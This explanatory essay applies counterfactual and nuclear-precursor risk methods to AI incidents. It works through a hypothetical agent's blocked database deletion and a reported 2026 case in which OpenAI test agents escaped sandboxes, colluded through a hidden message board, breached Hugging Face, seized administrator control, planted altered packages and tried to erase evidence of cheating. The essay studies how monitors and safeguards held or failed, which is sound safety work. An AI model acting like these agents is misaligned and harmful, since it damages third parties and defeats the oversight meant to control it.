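Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone can be hard. If the token had been valid, perhaps someone would have renewed it that morning and might have noticed that the approval step was off. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) studies this kind of reasoning, which alters the causes of a change as well as its effects. It cites evidence from Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013) that people reason this way more often when asked about causes. Pearl's procedure leaves the causes unchanged. Historians have a similar "minimal rewrite rule", which allows only the smallest changes needed to produce the alternative. For the token, that is probably a slightly later expiry time, with nobody logging in to renew it.

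The probability of necessity also leaves out how likely the change was, which is Woo's second question. If tokens are valid on 80% of mornings, the chance of a deletion is 0.80 × 0.625, or 50%.

### How a list of scenarios inflates the risk

Listing alternatives can make them seem more likely than they were. In an experiment reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001), experts on world politics judged how likely the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently. Some considered violent endings as a single group, while others first divided them into narrower kinds, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. Dividing them up, or "unpacking" them, raised the total probability the experts gave them, sometimes so much that the chances of peace and violence added up to more than 100%.

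The same could easily happen with the failed deletion. A grader might put the chance of permanent data loss at 5%. Asked separately about a corrupt backup, a backup the agent could also delete, a failed restore and a months-old backup, the same grader might give each 4%, for a total of 16%. The higher figure may be right, since the grader may have overlooked some of these paths at first. A total above 100% is certainly wrong, but below that the numbers alone don't show which answer is better.

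Woo's pandemic estimate may have the same problem. The lowest figure for each of the five diseases is 1%, so the total cannot fall much below 5%. Ten more diseases with the same minimum would raise the lowest possible total to about 14%, even if none of them had come close to causing a pandemic.

Training may not prevent the effect. Intelligence analysts who had recently learned a structured method for comparing hypotheses still showed it, although recalibrating and combining their estimates helped. Graders can at least divide the harmless endings as finely as the harmful ones and make the probabilities of all the endings add up to 100%.

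Some experts make the opposite mistake. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts tended to reject close calls that undermined their preferred explanation of the past, especially if they liked simple, settled answers. An engineer who designed the company's access controls might dismiss the possibility of a valid token as far-fetched for the same reason. Telling graders to consider fewer scenarios would make such dismissals easier.

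### When to stop

A stopping rule should therefore limit both the scenarios that graders add and the ones they dismiss. Under one reasonable version, the analyst changes as few things as possible and writes down each change, along with what stays fixed. The analyst must give a mechanism and a probability for each change, and stops searching when they can no longer give both. The worst scenario that meets this standard is the credible worst case. More extreme scenarios go on a separate list, with the reason for leaving each one out. None of the studies above tested this rule as a whole.

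The best probabilities are those estimated before the outcome. In 2004, for example, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm, but it turned away. Base rates, such as how often a storm would arrive at high tide, are the next best. An expert's guess is weaker, and the report should label it as a guess.

For the failed deletion, the first change is a valid token, which gives a 50% chance of deletion on the figures above. The second is a backup that fails to restore. If restores fail in one test out of twenty, independently of the token, the chance of permanent loss is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The analyst has no probability for a patient dying because of the missing records, so that outcome goes on the separate list.

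The analysis of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* shows where a search like this should stop. Three of the plant's six reactors were offline when the tsunami struck, and the wind blew most of the radioactivity out to sea. The paper considers what could have happened with all six running and the wind blowing south, and finds that radioactive caesium in a river that supplies Tokyo could have been four or five times higher. It gives this scenario a probability of 22.5%, apparently by multiplying a 90% chance that all the reactors were running by a 25% chance of that wind. If each of the three idle reactors is instead assumed to be offline 10% of the time, independently of the others, the result is about 18%. Readers can check the assumptions behind either figure. The paper then describes foreigners leaving Tokyo, residents following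 them and supply chains failing, but gives no probability for any of these steps. Under the rule, the contaminated river is the credible worst case and the exodus from Tokyo belongs on the extreme list.

### Disasters that looked far-fetched

A rule like this could exclude the worst disasters, since many looked far-fetched beforehand, but some would have passed. In 1994 hijackers planned to crash an Air France jet into the Eiffel Tower, and French commandos stopped them after a tip from an informant. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. That single change, with a clear mechanism and a rough probability, would have put an attack like 9/11 on the list seven years before it happened. A 1999 study estimated that an earthquake off Sumatra in 1833 had a magnitude of 8.8 to 9.2. A rupture of that size farther north would have threatened Sri Lanka and India with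 a tsunami, as one did in 2004.

Other disasters would have failed the test. An influential estimate put the largest possible earthquake off north-eastern Japan at about magnitude 8.2, so an analyst who trusted it would have given the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 no chance. Scientists also thought that tropical cyclones could not form very close to the equator, because the effect of the Earth's rotation is too weak there. An analyst who insisted on an accepted mechanism would have ruled out Cyclone Vamei, which formed there in December 2001 and came ashore about 60 kilometres from Singapore.

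The extreme list is partly a safeguard against such mistakes. If it records that a magnitude 9 earthquake was excluded because of the 8.2 estimate, anyone who later finds evidence against that estimate knows which scenario to reconsider. Some evidence against it already existed in Japan, including traces of a very large tsunami in 869. Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for scenarios nobody has thought of can also include some probability for mechanisms nobody yet accepts.

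These examples probably overstate how often far-fetched scenarios come true, because people chose them after the disasters had happened. Nobody has a comparable count of the scenarios that looked just as unlikely and never occurred. An analyst therefore has good reason to leave most extreme cases out of the probability calculation, provided that someone periodically reviews the reasons for excluding them. In the failed deletion, the company might exclude patient deaths because it has no hospital customers, and it would have to revisit that decision if a hospital signed up.

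## Sorting what stopped the harm into safeguards and luck

How likely each alternative was depends largely on whether a safeguard or luck stopped the real event. An analyst can tell the two apart in three steps:

1. List every point at which the event could have gone further, including points it never reached.
2. For each point, name what stopped the event there, or what would have had to stop it.
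3. Ask whether anyone put it there for that purpose, whether it was working, and how often it would work again.

The answers fall into five kinds:

| What stopped the harm | Example | How to judge whether it would work again |
|---|---|---|
| Designed safeguard | The approval step is on, and a person rejects the command | Test it under the conditions of the incident |
| Outsider's defence | The company that runs the database service cuts the agent off | Ask the outsider, and allow for weaker targets |
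| The model's own choice | The agent notices that the database is live and stops | Run the model again from the same point |
| The model's lack of ability | The agent tries to get a new token and can't | Give the same step to a newer model |
| Chance | The token has expired | Count how often the circumstance holds |

An outsider's defence is a safeguard from the outsider's point of view, but it belongs in a separate row because the AI developer didn't build it and usually can't test it, and the next organisation the developer's agent reaches may not have it. A model's lack of ability is the least durable of the five because developers are working to make models more capable.

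The amount of luck involved depends on how reliable the stop was, not just on whether it was a safeguard or an unplanned circumstance. A company that escapes harm because of a safeguard that works half the time has been about as lucky as someone who correctly calls a coin toss. If a safeguard works with probability $r$ each time, independently, it holds through $n$ events with probability $r^n$. For five events, that is about 3% when $r$ is 50%, and 95% when $r$ is 99%. Some unplanned circumstances are also dependable. The gentle terrain that helped the Boeing 737 escape at Belfast will be there for the next aircraft, though some other airports lack it. An analyst should therefore record both the kind of stop and an estimate of its reliability.

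The failed deletion had four points at which something could have prevented or limited the harm. The approval step, the designed safeguard, was off, so only the expired token stopped the command. That counts as luck, even though the database checked the token correctly, because the check only blocks callers without a valid token, and this agent had one on most mornings. If tokens are valid on 80% of mornings, the check would stop the command on only one morning in five. The protection would be partly design if someone had deliberately kept tokens short-lived to limit what a stray agent could do.

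The other two points come after a deletion. The company has an alarm that alerts staff when many records disappear at once, and it has backups. The command deleted nothing, so the incident doesn't show whether either works. The company can find out by deleting dummy records, timing the response, and restoring the records from a backup.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real case is harder to sort. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on August 26. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

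The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given weakness to break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but all the agents could reach one internal service for installing software packages. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

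In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other notes in the package service. By May 26 agents had used the service to reach the internet, and on June 26 other agents gained administrator control of the service. The agents' heavy use brought it down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

Within about a day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but expected a grader to check that they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents looked for information about the grader, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find it there.

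On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. On July 11 agents used credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test.

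Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

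The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private data, including a 731 MB file of test material from a user's account. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, it was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected. It had found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

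The actual severity was therefore limited, but the agents had enough access to do much more. Many people download models and software from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have spread to other organisations. An agent proposed a change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a misleading description, which set off an automated test run. The change never reached Hugging Face's products. The proposal was marked "do not merge", which suggests that the agent was only trying to trigger the test run. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether Hugging Face's staff closed the proposal, which would count as an outsider's defence, or the agent did, which would be the model's own choice.

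### Warnings that came earlier

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service. They fixed the flaw they had found, but the response leaders did not realise how important the message board was.

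In June and July, the monitoring worked but was followed by bad decisions. An alert only prevents harm if someone acts on it, so an analyst should treat the alert and the response as one safeguard and estimate how often both work. Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Anzenna, a security vendor, Hugging Face's AI-based tools correctly combined several ambiguous signals into evidence of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call heard about it. The attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

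OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The accompanying summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Hindsight bias is a danger here, so the fairest test is what people knew at the time. On June 27, responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a shared service and using it to move around the network. The decision to let the test continue looks weak even without knowledge of the Hugging Face attack. The May observation is harder to judge without knowing how much that team saw and whom it told.

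### What stopped the agents

OpenAI's designed safeguards delayed the agents more than they stopped them. Its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent then found another way out. The repairs of July 5 and 6 closed one route to administrator control, but other routes remained. Several of these controls depended on the same package service, so they were less independent than they looked.

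The alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the agents, though six days too late to help Hugging Face. Staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors used by the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the sensors. Another group of agents might, so this alert is only moderate evidence that the same safeguard would work again.

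Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion into its systems, so OpenAI can't count them as part of its own containment. Hugging Face's access limits also blocked one agent's attempts to read a wider set of secrets, although other agents obtained many secrets elsewhere. The company had a security team, automated detection and enough computing power to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with AI. If the agents had thought that a small company or a university laboratory held information about the grader, they might have met much less resistance.

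The agents' own choices made some difference. Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and declined to join. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the email apparently also found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack, so its objection to one unethical act did not mean that it would object to others.

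Overall, agents choosing not to take part was a weak barrier. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One that hesitated went ahead after another posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. A single refusal also did little, because hundreds of agents were sharing what they found and another could do what the first had declined to do.

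Some plans failed because the agents couldn't carry them out. They tried to delete earlier evidence of cheating from their records and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, had not succeeded by July 13. Protection that depends on agents' lack of ability can disappear quickly. After the rebuild, agents tried and failed to regain administrator control of the package service, but by July 13 they had found a method that worked.

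Agents planted altered software in OpenAI's package service under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. The plan may have failed by chance, since OpenAI believes that a system that started or restarted at the right time could have run the software. But Wijk and colleagues thought it plausible that the plan could never have worked, which would mean the agents lacked the ability.

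The clearest case of luck was at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. They did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI did not yet know of a link between its agents and Hugging Face, so this was presumably not an attempt to stop the attack. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but the remaining agents still took database credentials and source code over the following day. The mass stop therefore probably limited the scale of the attack more than its depth.

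Luck both limited the harm and added to it. If the agents had known that nobody was checking how they got their flags, they could have submitted them on July 8 and might never have accessed Hugging Face. An estimate of how much worse the incident could have been should also include ways it could have been milder.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but also an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that influenced one another. It noted that the safeguards on its public products were not in place during the test. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on records of the attack and found that the reviewer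 would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Those results apply to a different event, in which a customer uses the model with the product's safeguards on. They matter less for the next internal test of hacking ability, because those tests deliberately run without some safeguards. The more relevant claim there is that OpenAI's current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current monitoring includes those improvements, it would perform better on this incident than on a new one.

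An alert would have stopped the attack early only if staff had also paused the test. As a made-up example, if the monitor had a 90% chance of alerting staff and they had a 50% chance of then pausing the test, the attack would have stopped early 45% of the time. On June 27, an alert reached staff and they let the test run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may help as much as the better monitor.

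Describing the incident as an outlier is less convincing. Agents gained administrator control of the package service on June 26, July 13 and July 19, and a different model was responsible the third time. Wijk and colleagues add that researchers they spoke to had seen the models create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and that agents from other companies had done so too. The exact combination of causes may have been rare, but agents had repeatedly shown most of the behaviours that led to the incident.

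Researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI partly agrees and also plans to change how it trains models.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. The two August reports provided many of these details, particularly about the agents' reasoning.

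### What the investigators could not test

Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigation did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended, so the public evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also stopped at July 13, so it did not cover the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

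The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the biggest gap for estimating counterfactual severity. Nobody reported that the agents destroyed Hugging Face's data or altered its public models. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and neither kind of damage would obviously have helped with that. So the agents may have been unwilling to do serious damage, or they may have had no reason to. These explanations imply very different risks for an agent whose task does give it a reason, and we can't tell from the evidence which is correct.

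An obvious way to find out would be to put the main model back in the same situation, change the incentives and see what it does. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and according to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the most informative experiment. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so it could still allow the experiment under tight controls.

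The transcripts are a limited substitute. They were too long for people to read in full during six days on OpenAI's premises, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable. The examples of agents holding back for ethical reasons therefore deserve some caution. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in their text.

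According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations in which investigators can search a model's training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, run ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such tests could help show where the willingness to attack came from and whether it extends to more destructive acts. Without them, or access to the model, an analyst should record as unknown the chance that these agents would have caused serious damage, and should not treat their restraint as a safeguard.

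## Calculating how close an event came to an accident

An analyst who knows what stopped the harm, and how often each of those things would stop it again, can estimate the chance of an accident mostly by multiplying probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants, has made such estimates for reactor incidents since 1979. Much of its method would work for the failed deletion.

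### The nuclear precursor programme

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, which damaged a reactor core in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* traces the programme to a 1978 report by a review group that wanted analysts to examine potentially significant precursors as they appeared. A precursor is an event that would have led to a defined accident, in this case severe damage to the reactor core, if further specified failures had occurred.

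The programme's main measure is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core ends up damaged given what has already gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the basic threshold for a precursor at one in a million. An event with a probability of one in a thousand or more is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

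Some events could start an accident, such as a reactor losing its power supply from the grid. In other cases, safety equipment is out of order but nothing happens that requires it. NRC staff then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, counting one year at most. In 2010, for example, a failed valve disabled part of a cooling system at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. There was no fire at the time, but one could have led to a situation the operators could not recover from. The NRC put the added risk of core damage at 7 in 10,000.

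Analysts need a way to discard trivial events, because almost anything can precede a disaster if they assume enough further failures. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, points out that if the NRC paired every event with a ruptured reactor vessel, a burned-out light bulb in a plant's office building would be a precursor. The NRC therefore has a laboratory check each plant report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of grid power or the failure of a safety system. For each remaining report, an analyst often starts with a rough calculation based on pessimistic assumptions, and can stop if the result is below the threshold.

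In 2024 plants filed 165 event reports. The laboratory's screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors. Nine came from eight of the 24 reports, because one report covered a fault that affected two reactors. The tenth was a failed emergency generator for which the plant had filed no report. Nine of the ten had a probability between one in a million and one in 100,000, and the NRC had not settled the category of the other.

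The NRC's threshold for counting an event as a precursor is sometimes higher than a one in a million chance of core damage. For events that could start an accident, the threshold rises to the plant's own risk of core damage from losing its normal means of removing heat, if that is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns from being counted as precursors. In March 2024, for example, a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and burned, and the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC estimated a 6 in a million chance of core damage but did not count the event as a precursor, because the threshold for Waterford was 18 in a million.

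The programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The number of near misses in a year is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the year was. Combining precursors into an accident rate takes further steps.

Lochbaum, writing for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that the programme was worth the effort. He argued that the plant and the industry had already identified the necessary fixes by the time an analysis was finished, and he knew of no case in which a result had sped up or delayed a fix. The NRC has since reported that its analyses take much less time. It also has a separate procedure that produces a risk estimate within several days, which it uses to decide how thoroughly to inspect a plant. An AI developer deciding whether to pause an agent would need a similarly quick estimate, and could do the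 careful analysis later.

### What failed stays failed

The NRC keeps a computer model of each plant that covers many possible routes to core damage, with a probability for each failure along the way. To analyse an event, the staff write a timeline and check that the model matches the plant as it was at the time. They then enter the event into the model. For example, if the reactor lost grid power, they set the probability of that loss to 1 and the probability of every other starting event to 0.

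The central rule is what the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017) calls the "failure memory approach". Equipment that failed during the event is treated as failed, while everything else, including equipment that was never needed, is treated as if it could have failed, usually at its normal rate. If one pump failed and another ran perfectly, the model contains one broken pump and one that could fail at its normal rate.

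Without the second part of the rule, every near miss would have an accident probability of zero, because something always worked. The first part stops analysts from counting a safeguard that wasn't there. The rule also limits speculation. If pump A failed but a failure of pump B would have been worse, the analyst may assume that B failed instead only in a separate check of how much that assumption changes the result.

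NRC staff treat repairs during the event similarly. They first calculate the risk as if the crew had repaired nothing, then account for the chance that the crew could have restored the equipment in time. In four of the most serious precursors from 2010 to 2012, operators did restore the failed equipment. Counting these repairs lowered the NRC's risk estimates, but not to zero.

The best-known result is for an earlier event, a fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the plant's electrical cables. The fire burned for over six hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Workers kept the core covered with water by fetching cable from a warehouse and improvising power connections to other pumps. The core was undamaged, but the NRC gives the event a conditional core damage probability of 0.4.

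That figure is high because the workers' success depended on things nobody had arranged for the purpose. As Lochbaum explains, the warehouse did not have to stock the cable, the substitute pumps got less testing than safety equipment, and one mistake could have used up the little time available.

Even an event with a much lower figure can deserve attention. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at one in a thousand, the lowest value that counts as significant. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted. The estimate for Davis-Besse may still have been reasonable, because it covers only that event and not the chance that the same fault would occur elsewhere.

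### The failed deletion as an event tree

An event tree is a diagram that follows one starting event forward through each safeguard or circumstance, with a probability at every branch. The textbook chapter *Event trees* recommends it especially for accidents that several safeguards are meant to prevent. A fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

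For the failed deletion, the starting event is the agent's delete command, which the analyst assigns a probability of 1 because it happened. The approval step was off, so it stays off in the calculation. The expired token stopped the command, but under the NRC's rule the analyst must allow for the chance that the token could have been valid. The alarm and the backup were never needed, so the analyst gives both their normal failure rates.

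Suppose the company has better figures than the rough ones used so far. Its records show that tokens are valid 90% of the time, and that a valid token would have let this command through. In tests, the alarm fails 30% of the time and a restore from backup fails 10% of the time. If the alarm works, staff can undo the deletion at almost no cost, because the database keeps deleted records for an hour. If the alarm fails, the company must restore from backup, which costs $0.5 million in lost business and staff time. Losing the records permanently would cost $20 million.

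| Token | Alarm | Restore from backup | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Not needed | Not needed | 0.1 | None |
| Valid | Works | Not needed | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | None |
| Valid | Fails | Works | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243 | $0.5 million |
| Valid | Fails | Fails | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027 | $20 million |

The probabilities add up to 1, which is a quick check that no branch is missing. The conditional accident probability, with permanent loss as the accident, is 0.027, or about 1 in 37. The expected harm is

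$$0.027 \times \$20{,}000{,}000 + 0.243 \times \$500{,}000 = \$661{,}500$$

Permanent loss accounts for $540,000 of this, although it is the least likely outcome.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst classifies the token. The token stops a command on one day in ten, but an analyst might write that "access controls blocked the command" and enter them as a safeguard that works 95% of the time. The command would then get through only 5% of the time, and the chance of permanent loss would be 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015. That is 18 times too low, and it reduces the expected harm to $36,750.

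The NRC's thresholds do not apply to this result. A probability of 0.027 is 27 times the level at which the NRC considers a nuclear event significant, but the accident here is a $20 million loss, not a damaged reactor. A developer would have to choose its own thresholds for each kind of accident it defines.

The company can also calculate the risk from having the approval step off, separately from this command. Suppose the step was off for three months, and the agent sends a delete command to the live database twice a year on average. The company would expect an average of 0.5 commands in that time, so the chance of permanent loss would be about 0.5 × 0.027, or 1.35%. If human approvers would have caught nine out of ten such commands, the chance with the step on would have been 0.135%, so switching it off added about 1.2 percentage points. When an event involves both kinds of risk, the NRC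 calculates both and reports the higher, which here is the 2.7% for the command itself.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.1 assumes that a failed alarm says nothing about whether the backup will work. But suppose both depend on the same storage system, and trouble there often disables the two together. The correct calculation uses the chance that the restore fails given that the alarm has failed:

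$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{alarm fails}) \times P(\text{restore fails} \mid \text{alarm fails})$$

If the restore fails half the time once the alarm has failed, the chance of permanent loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. That is five times the earlier answer, and the expected harm rises to about $2.8 million. The company could easily have missed this in its tests. If it ran them all on days when the storage system and the alarm were working, the 10% failure rate is accurate only for such days and is far too low for days when both have failed.

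Nuclear analysts call this common-cause failure. The NRC groups similar components, such as a plant's emergency generators, and uses operating records to estimate how often a fault in one comes with faults in others. When a lapse such as poor maintenance has disabled one component, the analyst assumes that the same lapse could have disabled the rest of the group, even if an inspection later finds the others in good condition. Their good condition is one of the things that went right, so under the failure memory approach the analyst cannot use it to reduce their chance of failure to zero.

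The rule may overstate the risk, for example when a plant has taken steps to keep one fault from spreading. The NRC lets officials consider such steps when they judge the result, but analysts may not lower the calculated number to reflect them. This makes estimates easier to compare but less accurate in some cases.

The NRC's standard models look for common causes only among similar components within a system, so an analyst would have to add a link between an alarm and a backup by hand. The reason for the failure that did occur can help the analyst judge whether other safeguards are likely to fail too. If someone switched off the approval step because the team routinely disables anything that slows its work, the alarm may be off more often than tests suggest. There is less reason to suspect the alarm if someone switched the step off by mistake during an upgrade. AI safeguards can also share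 less obvious weaknesses. If a company uses one language model as the agent and a copy of it as the monitor, the copy may miss the same problems as the original.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers lack the NRC's decades of failure records. This matters less for an event like the failed deletion, because most of the branches concern ordinary software that the company can test. It is harder to estimate how often an agent would act differently in the same situation, but replaying the incident can help.

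No AI developer has a risk model as complete as the NRC's plant models, but even the NRC's models have gaps. In 2024 most of them still left out fires and floods inside the plant, almost fifty years after the Browns Ferry fire. The NRC fills such gaps with other studies and judgement, and uses what it learns from each event to improve the models. A developer could likewise start with a small tree for one incident and add to it after the next. The tree also needs Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for unforeseen scenarios. Giving that entry a 1% chance of permanent loss would add about $200,000 to the expected harm from the failed deletion.

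The biggest difference between an AI system and a pump is that the AI system can look for new ways to fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that AI systems can create failure paths that are missing from a standard event diagram. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The agent that got past OpenAI's network controls before the Hugging Face attack is an example.

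In the tree above, an expired token ends the event because the agent gave up in the real incident. But the agent's giving up was also something that went right, so the NRC's rule requires assigning a probability that it would have continued. If the agent had a 20% chance of obtaining a new token and trying again, the command would get through with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the chance of permanent loss would rise only from 2.7% to 2.76%. The change is small because the token check had only a 10% chance of blocking the first attempt.

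The same persistence weakens a strong safeguard much more. If a control blocks 95% of commands, but the agent finds a way around 20% of those blocks, commands get through 24% of the time instead of 5%. The 95% success rate may still be accurate for a single attempt. For agents, an analyst should ask at each branch what the agent does after being blocked, and whether it might disable a later safeguard in the process. For instance, an agent that deletes old backups to free up space would make the alarm and the restore fail together, even if they shared no equipment.

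### Risk assessments for AI so far

In 2025, several groups proposed ways to quantify AI risk. They mostly estimated future risk and did not calculate how close a particular incident had come to an accident, but their methods for handling missing data are also useful for analyzing incidents.

The most detailed of these comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks to estimate how much AI increases the damage that attackers do in a year. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is roughly

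$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues broke down an attack's chance of success by step, and first estimated every figure for attackers who made little or no use of AI. They then asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking tests. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover many more questions.

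In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about probabilities. The language models gave probabilities similar to the experts' but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities. If the same pattern holds for incidents, the $20 million figure in the failed deletion may need a wider range than the 10% chance that a restore fails. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

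A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sets out the general method. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each figure. A computer then draws a value at random from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of results supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". The paper also reviews other attempts, including one by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI and measured how much AI reduces the cost of the hardest steps in an attack.

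Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, are more cautious about precision. In their method, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The method is meant to cover many kinds of harm, but it covers each in less detail. According to Murray and colleagues, it estimates likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

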